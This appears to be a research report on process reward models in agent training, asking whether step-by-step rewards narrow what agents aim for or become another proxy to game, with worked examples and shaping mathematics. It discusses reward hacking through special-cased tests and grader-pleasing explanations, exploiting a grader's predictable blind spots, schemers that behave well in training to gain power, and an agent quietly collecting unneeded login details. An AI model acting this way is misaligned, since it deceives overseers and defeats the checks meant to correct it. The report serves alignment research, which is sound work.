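# Process reward models and the goals AI agents learn: a tighter constraint or a second proxy to game

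## What step-by-step rewards are and what narrowing a goal would mean

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of another AI model's work, such as the lines of a mathematical solution or the actions of an agent that edits software. Developers use the scores to choose the best of several attempts and as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Rewarding only the final result takes fewer resources. Much of the early work on PRMs dealt with mathematics, and researchers have since built them for agents, which are language models that work through long tasks by calling tools and reading the results.

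Safety researchers are also interested in PRMs because reinforcement learning affects what a model tries to bring about as well as how good it is at the task. Many different aims can lead to the same successful result. Scoring every step might rule out some of those aims, or it might just give the model a second imperfect grader to satisfy.

### One reward for forty steps

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug in a billing program that gives some customers the wrong due date. The agent reads files, runs the tests, blames the wrong module, edits it, undoes the edit, finds the real fault, changes three lines and runs the tests again. This takes 40 steps. The tests pass, so the agent receives a reward of 1. It would have received 0 if they had failed.

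The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and the computer's responses. A *step* is any unit of the trajectory that receives its own score, which in this report is one round of reasoning, tool call and response.

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows what becomes of the single reward. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

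advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four of eight attempts pass. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every passing attempt gets +1 and every failing attempt gets −1. Training then applies that one number to every action in the attempt. It reinforces the mistaken edit in the successful trajectory as strongly as the three-line repair, and it discourages a sound diagnosis in a failed attempt as strongly as the mistake that caused the failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that such equal credit dilutes the signal where it is most informative.

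A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) adds that a result carries the full bit only when the agent succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result conveys less information. At a 90% success rate, it carries about 0.47 bits. Some agent tasks run to more than a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so training on their pass or fail results yields less than one bit per million tokens.

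A model can still learn a lot from few bits of feedback, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats as a puzzle. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives roughly 320,000 bits if every attempt supplies one. Updating a small add-on of 3 million parameters worked as well there as updating the whole model. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, provided the data cover the possible situations well enough. So one attempt doesn't show which steps were useful, but many varied attempts can, because the mistaken edit will also appear in many failed attempts.

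However, more attempts of the same kind do not reveal the agent's aim. An agent that aims for correct due dates repairs the code and earns a reward of 1. An agent that aims for a passing test suite or its grader's approval does the same, as long as an honest repair is the easiest way to get it.

### What a step score measures

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. A *process reward* is a reward for an individual step. A PRM computes it from the task and everything up to and including the step in question:

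r_t = PRM(task, steps 1 to t)

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses essentially this form. A trained PRM is one kind of *step grader*. A prompted language model, a fixed rule or a person can also grade steps.

Process rewards and outcome rewards are not sharply distinct. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as any function that splits a trajectory into pieces and gives each piece a reward. Under that definition, a model that scores only outcomes is a PRM that treats the whole trajectory as one piece. Rewarding each step also doesn't always involve assessing each step. *AttnSR* (2026) describes a method that keeps the final reward and derives extra rewards for the intermediate steps from it, using the policy's own attention (roughly, which earlier text the model drew on as it wrote).

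*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built PRMs for Alibaba's Qwen models, distinguishes two things a PRM's score can mean. The score may judge whether the current step is correct, or it may forecast whether the attempt will succeed from here. Models that make the forecast are called value models. Suppose the agent makes its mistaken edit at step 12. If the agent usually notices such mistakes, the chance of success may still be 70%. Now suppose a step makes the program return the right date only for the customers who appear in the tests. The step is wrong, but success is almost certain after it. A grader of correctness should give that step a low score, while an accurate forecaster would give it a high one, because it forecasts whether the program will pass the tests.

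Some developers reward a step for how much it changes the forecast chance of success, instead of for the forecast itself. A step that raises the forecast from 40% to 70% then earns 0.3. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*.

It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a solution only up to its first error, because it is unclear what would make a later step correct. This suits proofs better than agents, which may have to make mistakes to learn. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose PRMs on data-analysis agents. The PRMs accepted a step where the code ran and saved a map, although the map lacked the zone that the agent said it had drawn. They also penalized agents for guessing a column name, getting an error message and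 learning from it. When the PRMs chose among up to 16 attempts, they did no better than a majority vote. In response, Qiu and colleagues built a PRM that can run its own checks and has a third, neutral grade for mistakes that an agent can correct.

### Where step scores come from

People can score the steps, but their labels are slow and expensive to make. OpenAI's early experiments used human labels on mathematical reasoning, and its *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* claims that the approach has a safety benefit because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) extends human step labels to tool-using agents to test how well language models can grade the agents' steps.

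Sampling is the usual substitute. The developers stop an attempt after step t, let a model continue from that point several times, and count the successes. The result is a *Monte Carlo step label*, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the formula:

c_t = (successful continuations from step t) / (all continuations from step t)

If six of eight continuations after step 12 end with passing tests, the step's label is 0.75. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) calls this soft estimation. Its hard version labels the step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both labels are forecasts that depend on the model writing the continuations, because a strong model can succeed after a bad step and a weak one can fail after a good step. Labelling all 40 steps of the bug fix with eight continuations each would take 320 further runs. *Neglected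 Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls the method infeasible for complex, long tasks.

A language model can also judge each step. Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on these three kinds of label by how well the PRMs located the earliest error in a solution and how well they picked a correct answer from eight attempts.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Locating the first error (average F1) | Choosing among eight attempts (average accuracy) |
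|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests, though the gaps in the last column are small and a majority vote scored higher than all three, at 66.2%. The human labels also covered a different set of solutions, so only the judge and Monte Carlo labels can be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues found that models often reach correct answers through flawed steps, so a PRM that accepts those steps looks better when the test counts only answers. In many existing PRMs, the lowest score tended to fall on the final answer step, a sign that they had shifted towards grading outcomes.

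The remaining source dispenses with step labels. Yuan and colleagues train a model only on whether whole solutions are right, but they define its reward as a comparison of probabilities: how much likelier the solution is under the trained model than under a fixed reference model, on a logarithmic scale. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so the reward for the whole splits into a score for each step:

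r_t = β · log [ P_trained(step t | earlier steps) / P_reference(step t | earlier steps) ]

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores lies between the average and the best outcome reward across the reference model's continuations from that point. Their PRM beat a *Math-Shepherd*-style baseline with less than 1/38 of the training data, and adding step labels did not improve it further.

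The source of the step scores matters for what an agent learns to aim for. Monte Carlo labels and outcome-derived scores are both based on the outcome. If the billing program's tests miss the customers who have the problem, these scores will still favour steps that lead to passing those tests. Human labels and judges can add a separate opinion about how to do the work, along with their own mistakes.

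Wherever the step scores come from, developers often combine a trajectory's scores into one number, and the *aggregation rule* they use affects which behaviour is rewarded. Suppose 39 of the agent's steps score 0.9 and one bad step in the middle scores 0.1.

- The sum is 35.2. Extra steps raise it, whether or not the task needs them.
- The mean is 0.88, so the bad step almost disappears.
- The minimum is 0.1. Only the worst step counts.
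- The product is about 0.002, and it shrinks with every additional step that scores below 1.
- The last score is 0.9 and ignores everything before it.

Qiu and colleagues say the sum and the mean are the typical choices, while Zhang and colleagues use the product and Yuan and colleagues use the minimum.

### A wrong reward and a wrong aim

Every reward in these examples is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that the developers would reject if they understood it. The agent that fixes the due date only for the customers in the tests has hacked its reward. The fault is in the reward, which is 1 even though the program still has the bug.

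*Goal misgeneralization* can happen even when the reward is correct. The model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes several cases, including an agent in a simple grid world that earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. Shields protect the agent but earn nothing. In training episodes of 25 moves, monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields made sense. In test episodes of 200 moves, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The reward was correct, but training contained too few situations in which "collect shields" and "collect shields when monsters are near" called for different behaviour. Lengthening the training episodes to 100 moves produced more of these situations,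 and the problem went away.

The bug-fixing agent could go wrong in the same way. Even if its training tests were perfect, so that only true repairs passed, it could still learn to aim at passing tests rather than fixing bugs. The difference would show in a project whose tests are wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a flawed objective and a misgeneralized aim can also occur together.

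Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model based only on its behaviour, without claiming that the model represents the goal internally. *Goal content* here likewise means what a model's behaviour pursues, as shown by what the model does when candidate aims conflict. So an agent that games a grader does not necessarily aim for the grader's approval. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Special-casing the test customers does not by itself show this preference. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner points out that even a model's written remark about getting higher reward is ambiguous evidence of motive.

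*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists several motives that could produce the same gaming in training. The agent might be *reward-seeking*, choosing actions based on what it believes its grader rewards. It might have picked up a bundle of habits that happened to be rewarded. Or it might want to reach deployment because it can gain power there. These motives would lead to different behavior later. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to obtain reward as they became available, while an agent with habits tuned to the training tasks probably wouldn't come up with unfamiliar strategies.

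Good behaviour reveals no more about a model's goals than gaming does. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model has a strong reason to behave well on tests of its motives.

A model of that kind has a *beyond-episode goal*, an aim about what happens after the training task has ended. Carlsmith's example is a model rewarded in training for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn to aim at coins in the next ten minutes or at coins over all time, and both aims might earn the same reward, since nothing after ten minutes affects training. An episode here is the stretch of time over which training actively punishes a model for failing to plan, which can differ from what developers call an episode. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points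 to the next day's agent. A standard policy-gradient method learned to take the point. Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give, even though its design ignored rewards from later days.

### Two hypotheses about step rewards

The hopeful hypothesis, *narrowing*, is that with step rewards fewer unintended aims earn full training reward, and that the trained model follows the intended aim when aims conflict. The first part is a claim about the reward, so an experimenter can check it before any training. For example, they could instruct a capable model to pursue each of several aims (correct dates, passing tests, a pleased grader, influence after deployment), run it on the same bugs, and see which aims still earn full marks when a step grader is added to the tests. Checking the second part requires training two policies on the same tasks, one with outcome rewards and one with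 step rewards added, and then giving both a case where the aims call for different actions, such as a correct repair that a mistaken test rejects.

The *second proxy* hypothesis is that the step grader's errors become what training optimizes. To test it, an experimenter tracks the step scores alongside a measure not used in training, such as hidden tests or an expert's review. If the scores keep rising while the independent measure stalls or falls, and the gains come from steps that the grader misjudges, the hypothesis holds for that run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists PRMs as harder to hack than outcome models, but Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking when a policy trains against them, because their signals are noisier. They also conclude that outcome rewards sometimes give better results.

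Both hypotheses can be true of the same training run. Suppose the step grader reliably catches special-casing but overrates edits that come with a long, confident explanation. Passing the tests by any means no longer earns full reward, which rules out one unintended aim, but the policy learns to write long, confident explanations. A worse outcome is possible if the grader penalizes necessary exploration, as the PRMs in Qiu and colleagues' tests did, because an agent that is doing the job properly then loses reward. The set of aims that earn full reward may shrink but exclude the intended one, which is why narrowing also requires that the intended aim still earn full reward.

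## Arguments about which motivations step rewards leave in place

### The case for supervising steps

The argument for supervising steps starts from how easily a system can game a measured result. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which built the research assistant Elicit, pointed out that nobody knows how to specify an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them". Developers therefore reward results that seem good. A capable system will eventually produce that appearance by whatever means is easiest, which could include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Stuhlmüller and Byun propose judging the work by whether each part makes sense. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

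This works only if people can recognize a good step without seeing how it turns out. Ought planned to break long tasks into short ones that are meaningful on their own. A literature review, for example, becomes a series of questions such as whether a study is a randomized trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. In the billing program, a reviewer can easily approve "read the failing test", but needs some knowledge of the program to approve "the fault is in this module".

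The case for step rewards also assumes that rewarding good steps leads the model to reason well, and early claims about this were confident. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) called process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards an aligned chain of thought directly, while outcomes are only a proxy for aligned behaviour. OpenAI added that the method had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer option also performed better. That claim rested on a comparison of reward models choosing among finished solutions to mathematics problems, in which the step-trained model chose better. The comparison did not test what a policy comes to aim for when it trains against such a reward model, and OpenAI said it was unknown whether the results would hold outside mathematics.

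Ought's argument also assumes that each component has little unreadable computation and memory, which isn't true of many step-graded agents. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to limit both because that leaves a model little room for hidden knowledge. They accepted that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent, because training tunes its inner parts to whatever makes the whole network perform. An agent that reasons at length before a tool call, and then gets one score for the reasoning and the call together, has much more room for hidden knowledge.

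The argument of Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the *Cold Takes* series on AI risk, depends less on the model's reasoning being what it appears to be. According to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Karnofsky accepts that a model may learn to propose steps that look better than they are, but thinks this is unlikely to lead to an AI escaping human control. He thinks the greater danger is that a model does something harmful in the world, gets a better result because of it, and is rewarded without anyone noticing. His version of process supervision prevents this by having the supervisor judge a proposed step before anyone carries it out.

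Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* explains why he worries about training on outcomes. He and Soares, who is much more pessimistic about AI alignment, agree that ambitious training on outcomes would probably teach a model to avoid obviously dangerous actions only where an overseer could catch and penalize them.

A PRM's scores are often added to an outcome reward instead of replacing it. In that case the agent can still get reward by gaming the tests, and Karnofsky's argument doesn't directly apply. Whether the agent keeps gaming the tests depends on how much the step scores reduce that reward.

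### How training selects motivations

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, offers a way to work out which motivations step rewards leave in place. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the model's actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about a particular result. Like Shah and colleagues' account of goals, this definition describes only behaviour.

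Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Its main paths are:

action → tests passed → reward → influence in deployment → later consequences

action → reward-model score → reward

One can predict how strongly training favours a motivation by finding its target on the graph and checking whether pursuing that target would also increase the motivation's influence in deployment. The target doesn't have to cause the reward. For example, a model might aim to raise the reward number stored in the log files. If its best way to do this is to pass tests, the motivation gains influence, because passing tests also raises the reward used in training. The motivation gains no influence if the model edits the logs instead, since that leaves the reward used in training unchanged.

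In the bug-fixing example, a step grader replaces the single reward-model score with 40 scores. Each action affects its score through what the grader can observe about it, so a confident explanation can raise the score as well as good work can.

Three families of motivation can earn the maximum reward in this model. *Fitness-seekers* aim for influence in deployment or for something that closely causes it, such as reward. *Schemers*, the subject of Carlsmith's report, aim for something that influence in deployment would help them get, such as long-term power. The third family is a mixture of narrow motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. For example, an agent could earn the maximum by combining the motives "repair the fault", "satisfy a mistaken test when there is one" and "write a confident explanation when something will grade it", none of which would be enough alone.

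Reward-seeking is the best-known kind of fitness-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that an AI can seek reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes two related kinds, including the influence-seeker, which will give up reward to remain in use. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer high reward for bad behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept the offer, but an influence-seeker should decline because accepting would alert the developers.

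The other relative is an agent that cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. Step rewards could favour this one in particular. Basic policy-gradient methods reinforce the action at step t in proportion to its return:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, the test result at step 40 counts for 95% of its value at step 39 but only 17% at step 5. An early action then gets more credit for raising the step grader's scores soon afterward than for helping the tests pass later. Without discounting, the conflict disappears, because no action can change the rewards already received. Redwood Research notes that the common practice of capping update size can also give different actions slightly different incentives.

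An agent that cares only about its current action may be safer, since a single action gives it little opportunity to seize power. Developers might deliberately produce such agents by training on immediate approval. Redwood Research finds this only somewhat reassuring, because the agent could still cooperate with itself across separate actions.

### A worked example with four aims

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent fixes many bugs, and its reward for each is a test score plus an average step score, both between 0 and 1. The table gives the average reward for a competent model with each aim.

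| What the model aims for | Test score | Step score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| Pass the tests | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| Satisfy whatever grades it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| A beyond-episode goal, pursued for now by performing well | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

The model that aims to fix the bug loses test score because some tests wrongly reject a correct repair. It also loses some step score because the grader marks down honest attempts that lead nowhere. The test-passer writes special cases for the faulty tests, and the grader often marks these down. The other two models write the same special cases but present them in a way that the grader accepts.

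Without the step score, the intended aim earns the least reward, 0.15 less than the others. With the step score, it earns 0.30 more than test-passing, an unintended aim, but it falls further behind the top-scoring aim, from 0.15 to 0.25.

In a GRPO group with one attempt from each row, each earning its row's average, tests alone would give the bug-fixing attempt an advantage of −1.73 and the other three +0.58. With step scores, the bug-fixing attempt would have −0.22, the test-passing attempt −1.55, and the top two +0.88, so training would barely discourage the intended aim. But if test-passing disappeared and the other three attempts remained, the bug-fixing attempt's advantage would fall to −1.41, so the step score protects the intended aim mainly while the group contains a worse attempt.

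A more accurate grader could remove the disadvantage. The intended aim ties for first when:

(step score for honest work − step score for gamed work) ≥ (test score for gamed work − test score for honest work)

The right-hand side is 0.15 here, so the grader must score honest work at least 0.15 higher than gaming to offset the advantage that the mistaken tests give gaming. With honest work at 0.85, the step score for well-presented gaming must fall from 0.95 to 0.70 or lower.

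Suppose that gamed work scores 0.40 when the grader detects it and 0.95 when it doesn't. If the grader detects a share p of it, gaming earns 1.90 − 0.55p on average. How large p must be depends on how well the grader scores honest work:

| Step score for honest work | Total for honest work | Share of gaming the grader must detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 0.85 | 1.65 | 45% |
| 1.00 | 1.80 | 18% |

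A grader that penalizes honest exploration, as some of the PRMs tested by Qiu and colleagues did, therefore has to be extremely good at detecting gaming. It may be easier to give proper credit for reasonable dead ends, or to fix the tests. If honest repairs also averaged 0.95 on the tests, the grader would need no margin.

These thresholds assume that the model can't predict when the grader will miss gaming. Suppose the grader detects half of the gaming but always misses the same kinds. A model that has learned which kinds gets 1.90 by gaming those cases and 1.65 by working honestly in the rest, for an average of 1.775, which is more than it would get by always working honestly. Once a policy has had thousands of attempts to learn what a grader misses, the grader's average accuracy can therefore make the grader look safer than it is.

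Even a perfect grader gives the same reward to models with different aims if they do the same work. When honest work earns the most reward, a competent model that aims to satisfy its grader will do honest work, and so will the model with the beyond-episode goal. Both then earn as much as a model that aims to do honest work for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that better reward signals can get a fitness-seeker to do better work without aligning it. Such a model would still have no reason to do well on aspects of the work that it believes nobody will check.

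### What breaks a tie

When several motivations earn equal reward, factors other than reward must determine which one the model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris count all such factors as priors, by analogy with Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on prior expectations as well as new evidence.

Some of these priors favour the intended aim. A model trained first on human text may already have a clear idea of what fixing a bug means. It may also never try a form of gaming that would have earned more reward, in which case training can't reinforce it. Speed may also favour the intended aim. Carlsmith compares a good grader to a supervisor who is hard to manipulate and good at judging what will lead to long-term profit. An employee might get better reviews from such a supervisor by working directly for profit, without spending time thinking about the supervisor. Reasoning about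 a grader like that would likewise only slow the bug-fixing agent down.

Schemers have to take the extra step of concluding that good behaviour serves their long-term goal. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning could gradually disappear if training never requires it, leaving a fitness-seeker. But a very large number of long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, so there are many more ways to be a schemer than a fitness-seeker. Simplicity could favour both over a mixture of narrow motives, because a single goal covers every situation. A mixture does worse in unfamiliar training tasks, though it might be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

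Step rewards could change how much these priors matter. Scoring each step gives training more information per attempt, so it could move a model away from its starting tendencies faster. That helps if the grader is good, but if the grader has blind spots, the model could also find them sooner.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that gets caught using a particular hack early in training, stops trying it, and so never discovers a subtler version that would have earned reward. A step grader that catches clumsy special-casing in the first weeks might have this effect, even if it couldn't have caught a skilled version later. The grader could then narrow the model's aims without meeting the thresholds in the worked example. This effect would be hard to rely on, because it would depend heavily on the order in which the model happened to try things.

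Putting the best available grader into the reward also makes reward hacking harder to detect. Developers often catch it by comparing a model's training reward with a higher-quality check that they kept out of training, and they lose that independent comparison if they train against the check too. Redwood Research warns that removing every visible sign of fitness-seeking this way could leave developers with a schemer or an influence-seeker, either of which is harder to notice.

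### The thinking behind each graded step

Byrnes objects that process supervision only moves the boundary between process and outcome. Suppose an AI has to design cheaper laser sensors for cars. It thinks for a while, prints "Step 1 is to list the different technical approaches", thinks again and prints the next step. Each printed step is the outcome of thinking that the supervisor has not seen. Byrnes calls the expectation that this thinking matches the printed steps a hope rather than a plan.

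How serious this is depends on how much the AI thinks before each graded step. Byrnes is more concerned about an hour of thinking with a large scratchpad than about one pass through a small language model. Restricting the thinking, as Ought proposed, would ease his concern about hidden plans, but he doubts that an AI restricted this way could do much useful work. He separately objects to the resources that careful audits would require.

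Training on the printed steps also rewards whatever thinking leads to good ones, including planning ahead, inventing new strategies, noticing one's own confusion and predicting how an auditor will react. Byrnes worries that a model with these abilities has most of what it needs to carry out a harmful plan if it ever has a reason to.

Developers could respond by grading the written reasoning as well. The grader would then have more evidence, and a model that does all its planning in writing would find it harder to hide a plan. However, the model can learn to adjust its written reasoning too, since that is still output. Mallen and Shlegeris place step supervision on a spectrum that ends with methods that read a network's internal activity. A model has less deliberate control over that activity than over its words, so it would have more trouble faking it. Those methods can also fail in ordinary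 ways when developers train against them.

### Whether step rewards discourage longer-term goals

Byrnes's other main objection is that the model might come to want certain future results. An auditor approves a step partly because of what they expect it to lead to. For example, a reviewer might approve a change to the billing program because it should give customers the right dates next month. To predict the reviewer's decision, the model needs its own expectations about next month. Those expectations will tend to go along with high scores, so Byrnes thinks training will probably lead the model to value some of the future results themselves.

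He accepts that training would correct a model that gave up reward on its current step for a later result. But step rewards and later results rarely conflict in training. A model that cares about next month's dates will usually propose changes that the reviewer likes, so the step reward strengthens that concern along with everything else that produced the proposal. The conflict might first appear in a situation very different from training, where a capable model could do something irreversible before anyone could correct it.

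Wanting customers to have the right dates next month is harmless, but Carlsmith explains why training might not produce a goal like that. When people reward progress towards a distant result, they have to judge what they expect to happen, since they can't wait for the result. They may be able to tell that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years but not whether it will also do serious harm along the way. They would then give the same scores to a model that wants success without the harm and one that doesn't care about the harm. The model could also learn only to please the people scoring it and never acquire the long-term goal.

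In a reply that Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky says that misgeneralized goals can still cause trouble but that this seems "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. He also suggests that the proxies a model could learn may be less of a problem under process supervision. Byrnes allows that this may be true but says it would only show that outcome supervision is even worse. The two positions are compatible, because Karnofsky is comparing two ways to train a model, while Byrnes wants a strong positive reason to think that the resulting model won't be dangerous.

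The behavioral selection model helps to separate three cases that this exchange runs together.

Suppose a model acts on a beyond-episode goal during training. During the bug fix, it spends three steps collecting login details that it doesn't need but might use later. The tests still pass, so an outcome reward is no lower. A step grader can mark those three steps down, which selects against the goal, or at least against acting on it where the grader can see. This matters most before a model understands how its training works, since Carlsmith notes that a model without that understanding has no reason to hide such a goal.

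A model that already understands its training can leave the login details alone and wait. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that process supervision then makes no difference to how strongly training selects for schemers. A schemer will do whatever developers reward, because reward leads to deployment and deployment leads to what the schemer wants. In the worked example, it earns 1.90 with the flawed step grader and ties for first with an accurate one. If the grader reads the reasoning, the schemer may have to plan where the grader can't see, which could make it slower or less capable. This disadvantage comes from limiting where the model can think, so scoring only its tool calls wouldn't create it.

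In the remaining case, developers reward steps for appearing to advance a distant result, which may give the model a beyond-episode goal. Mallen and Shlegeris expect commercial pressure to encourage this, since a company that wants faster AI research can't wait years to measure each contribution but can ask a grader whether the current step looks like progress. A model trained this way might come to care about AI progress itself, because its developers designed the reward to track it.

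Byrnes's argument is most relevant to this last case, but it is about AIs that learn mostly by reinforcement and plan with a model of the world, and he cautions that his conclusions might not carry over to language models. Part of the argument doesn't depend on the kind of AI, because any grader that considers consequences gives a model some reason to predict them. It remains uncertain whether predicting consequences would lead a language model to care about them.

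Byrnes thinks much of Karnofsky's optimism about misgeneralization comes from imagining an AI that learns almost everything by imitating people. In the example Karnofsky gave Soares, a model trains on a huge amount of human text and then gets about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to direct it toward imitating one alignment researcher. Byrnes mostly agrees that such an AI would plan only in ways that people typically do, but he thinks the safety would come from the imitation and step supervision would add little. This reassurance weakens as more of an agent's ability comes from reinforcement learning, whether on steps or outcomes.

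Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI to do important research would be dangerous by default, partly because good conduct in humans is weak evidence about their goals. Suppose a model is trained to imitate a researcher, Alice, who secretly wants to turn the world into paperclips. She still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to get paperclips. The model could therefore predict her behaviour correctly while attributing almost any goal to her.

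## What the mathematics of step rewards settles

In the worked example with four aims, adding a step score changed how the aims ranked. But one can add step rewards in a way that never changes this ranking, however bad the grader is. This helps to separate faster learning from a different choice of behaviour, both of which people expect from step rewards.

### Step rewards that cancel

The method came out of a problem with simulated bicycles. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simpler example. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1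 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that the slides explain, take back the bonus when the agent loses ground. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any measure of how promising the state is. For a language-model agent, the state is the task plus the trajectory so far. A step from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward:

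F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount that training applies to later rewards, and Φ is 0 once the attempt ends. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F does not change which policies have the highest expected reward.

The proof is short when γ is 1. Over an attempt that passes through states s_0 to s_T, the extra rewards add up to:

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) = −Φ(s_0)

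Every potential between the first and last states is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so their total rewards all change by the same amount, and the better of two policies stays better by the same margin.

Suppose Φ is a grader's estimate of the chance that the billing program's tests will pass. The estimates before an agent's four steps are 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The steps earn +0.4, −0.1, +0.4 and −0.9, for a total of −0.2. A shorter attempt with estimates of 0.2 and 0.3 earns +0.1 and −0.3, also a total of −0.2.

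The estimates don't have to be accurate, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. If the agent used a confident explanation to push the last estimate from 0.9 to 0.99, it would earn 0.09 more on the third step and lose 0.09 more on the fourth.

The rewards and deductions have to balance exactly, though. Without the final deduction, the long attempt would keep 0.7 and the short one 0.1, so the agent would gain by finishing in a state that the grader overrates. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that developers have to impose this condition explicitly when the potential is learned.

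The discount in F must also match the one used in training. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this condition for potentials defined over whole histories. If training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step but F uses undiscounted differences in potential, the long attempt's extra reward is −0.02 and the short one's is −0.17, so the longer attempt has an advantage again.

Retraining the grader during training changes the potential, and *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Bahrpeyma describes an extended version that allows the potential to change, provided that the same value is used for a state when one step reaches it and when the next step leaves it. If developers recompute only one of these two values from stored attempts, the terms no longer cancel.

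### What other ways of adding up scores pay for

Nothing cancels if developers pay the agent the estimates themselves instead of the changes in them.

| Rule | Long attempt (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9) | Short attempt (0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes, with Φ = 0 at the end | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.3 |

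Adding up step scores favors longer attempts. If passing the tests adds 1 point, the long attempt earns 2.2 even when it fails, while the short one earns only 1.5 when it passes. The imbalance grows as tasks get longer, because 40 steps scored from 0 to 1 can contribute up to 40 points. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses can make it worthwhile to delay finishing. Giving each milestone bonus only once avoids this but can still change which approach earns the most reward. For example, an approach that passes 60% of the time and always collects a one-time bonus of 0.3 earns 0.9 on average, while one that passes 80% of the time without the bonus earns 0.8.

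Averaging step scores encourages padding. Two steps that score 0.8 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.6, and adding three routine file reads that score 0.9 each raises it to 0.78. Leaving out the weaker step instead would raise the mean to 0.8, even if that step was the experiment that located the bug.

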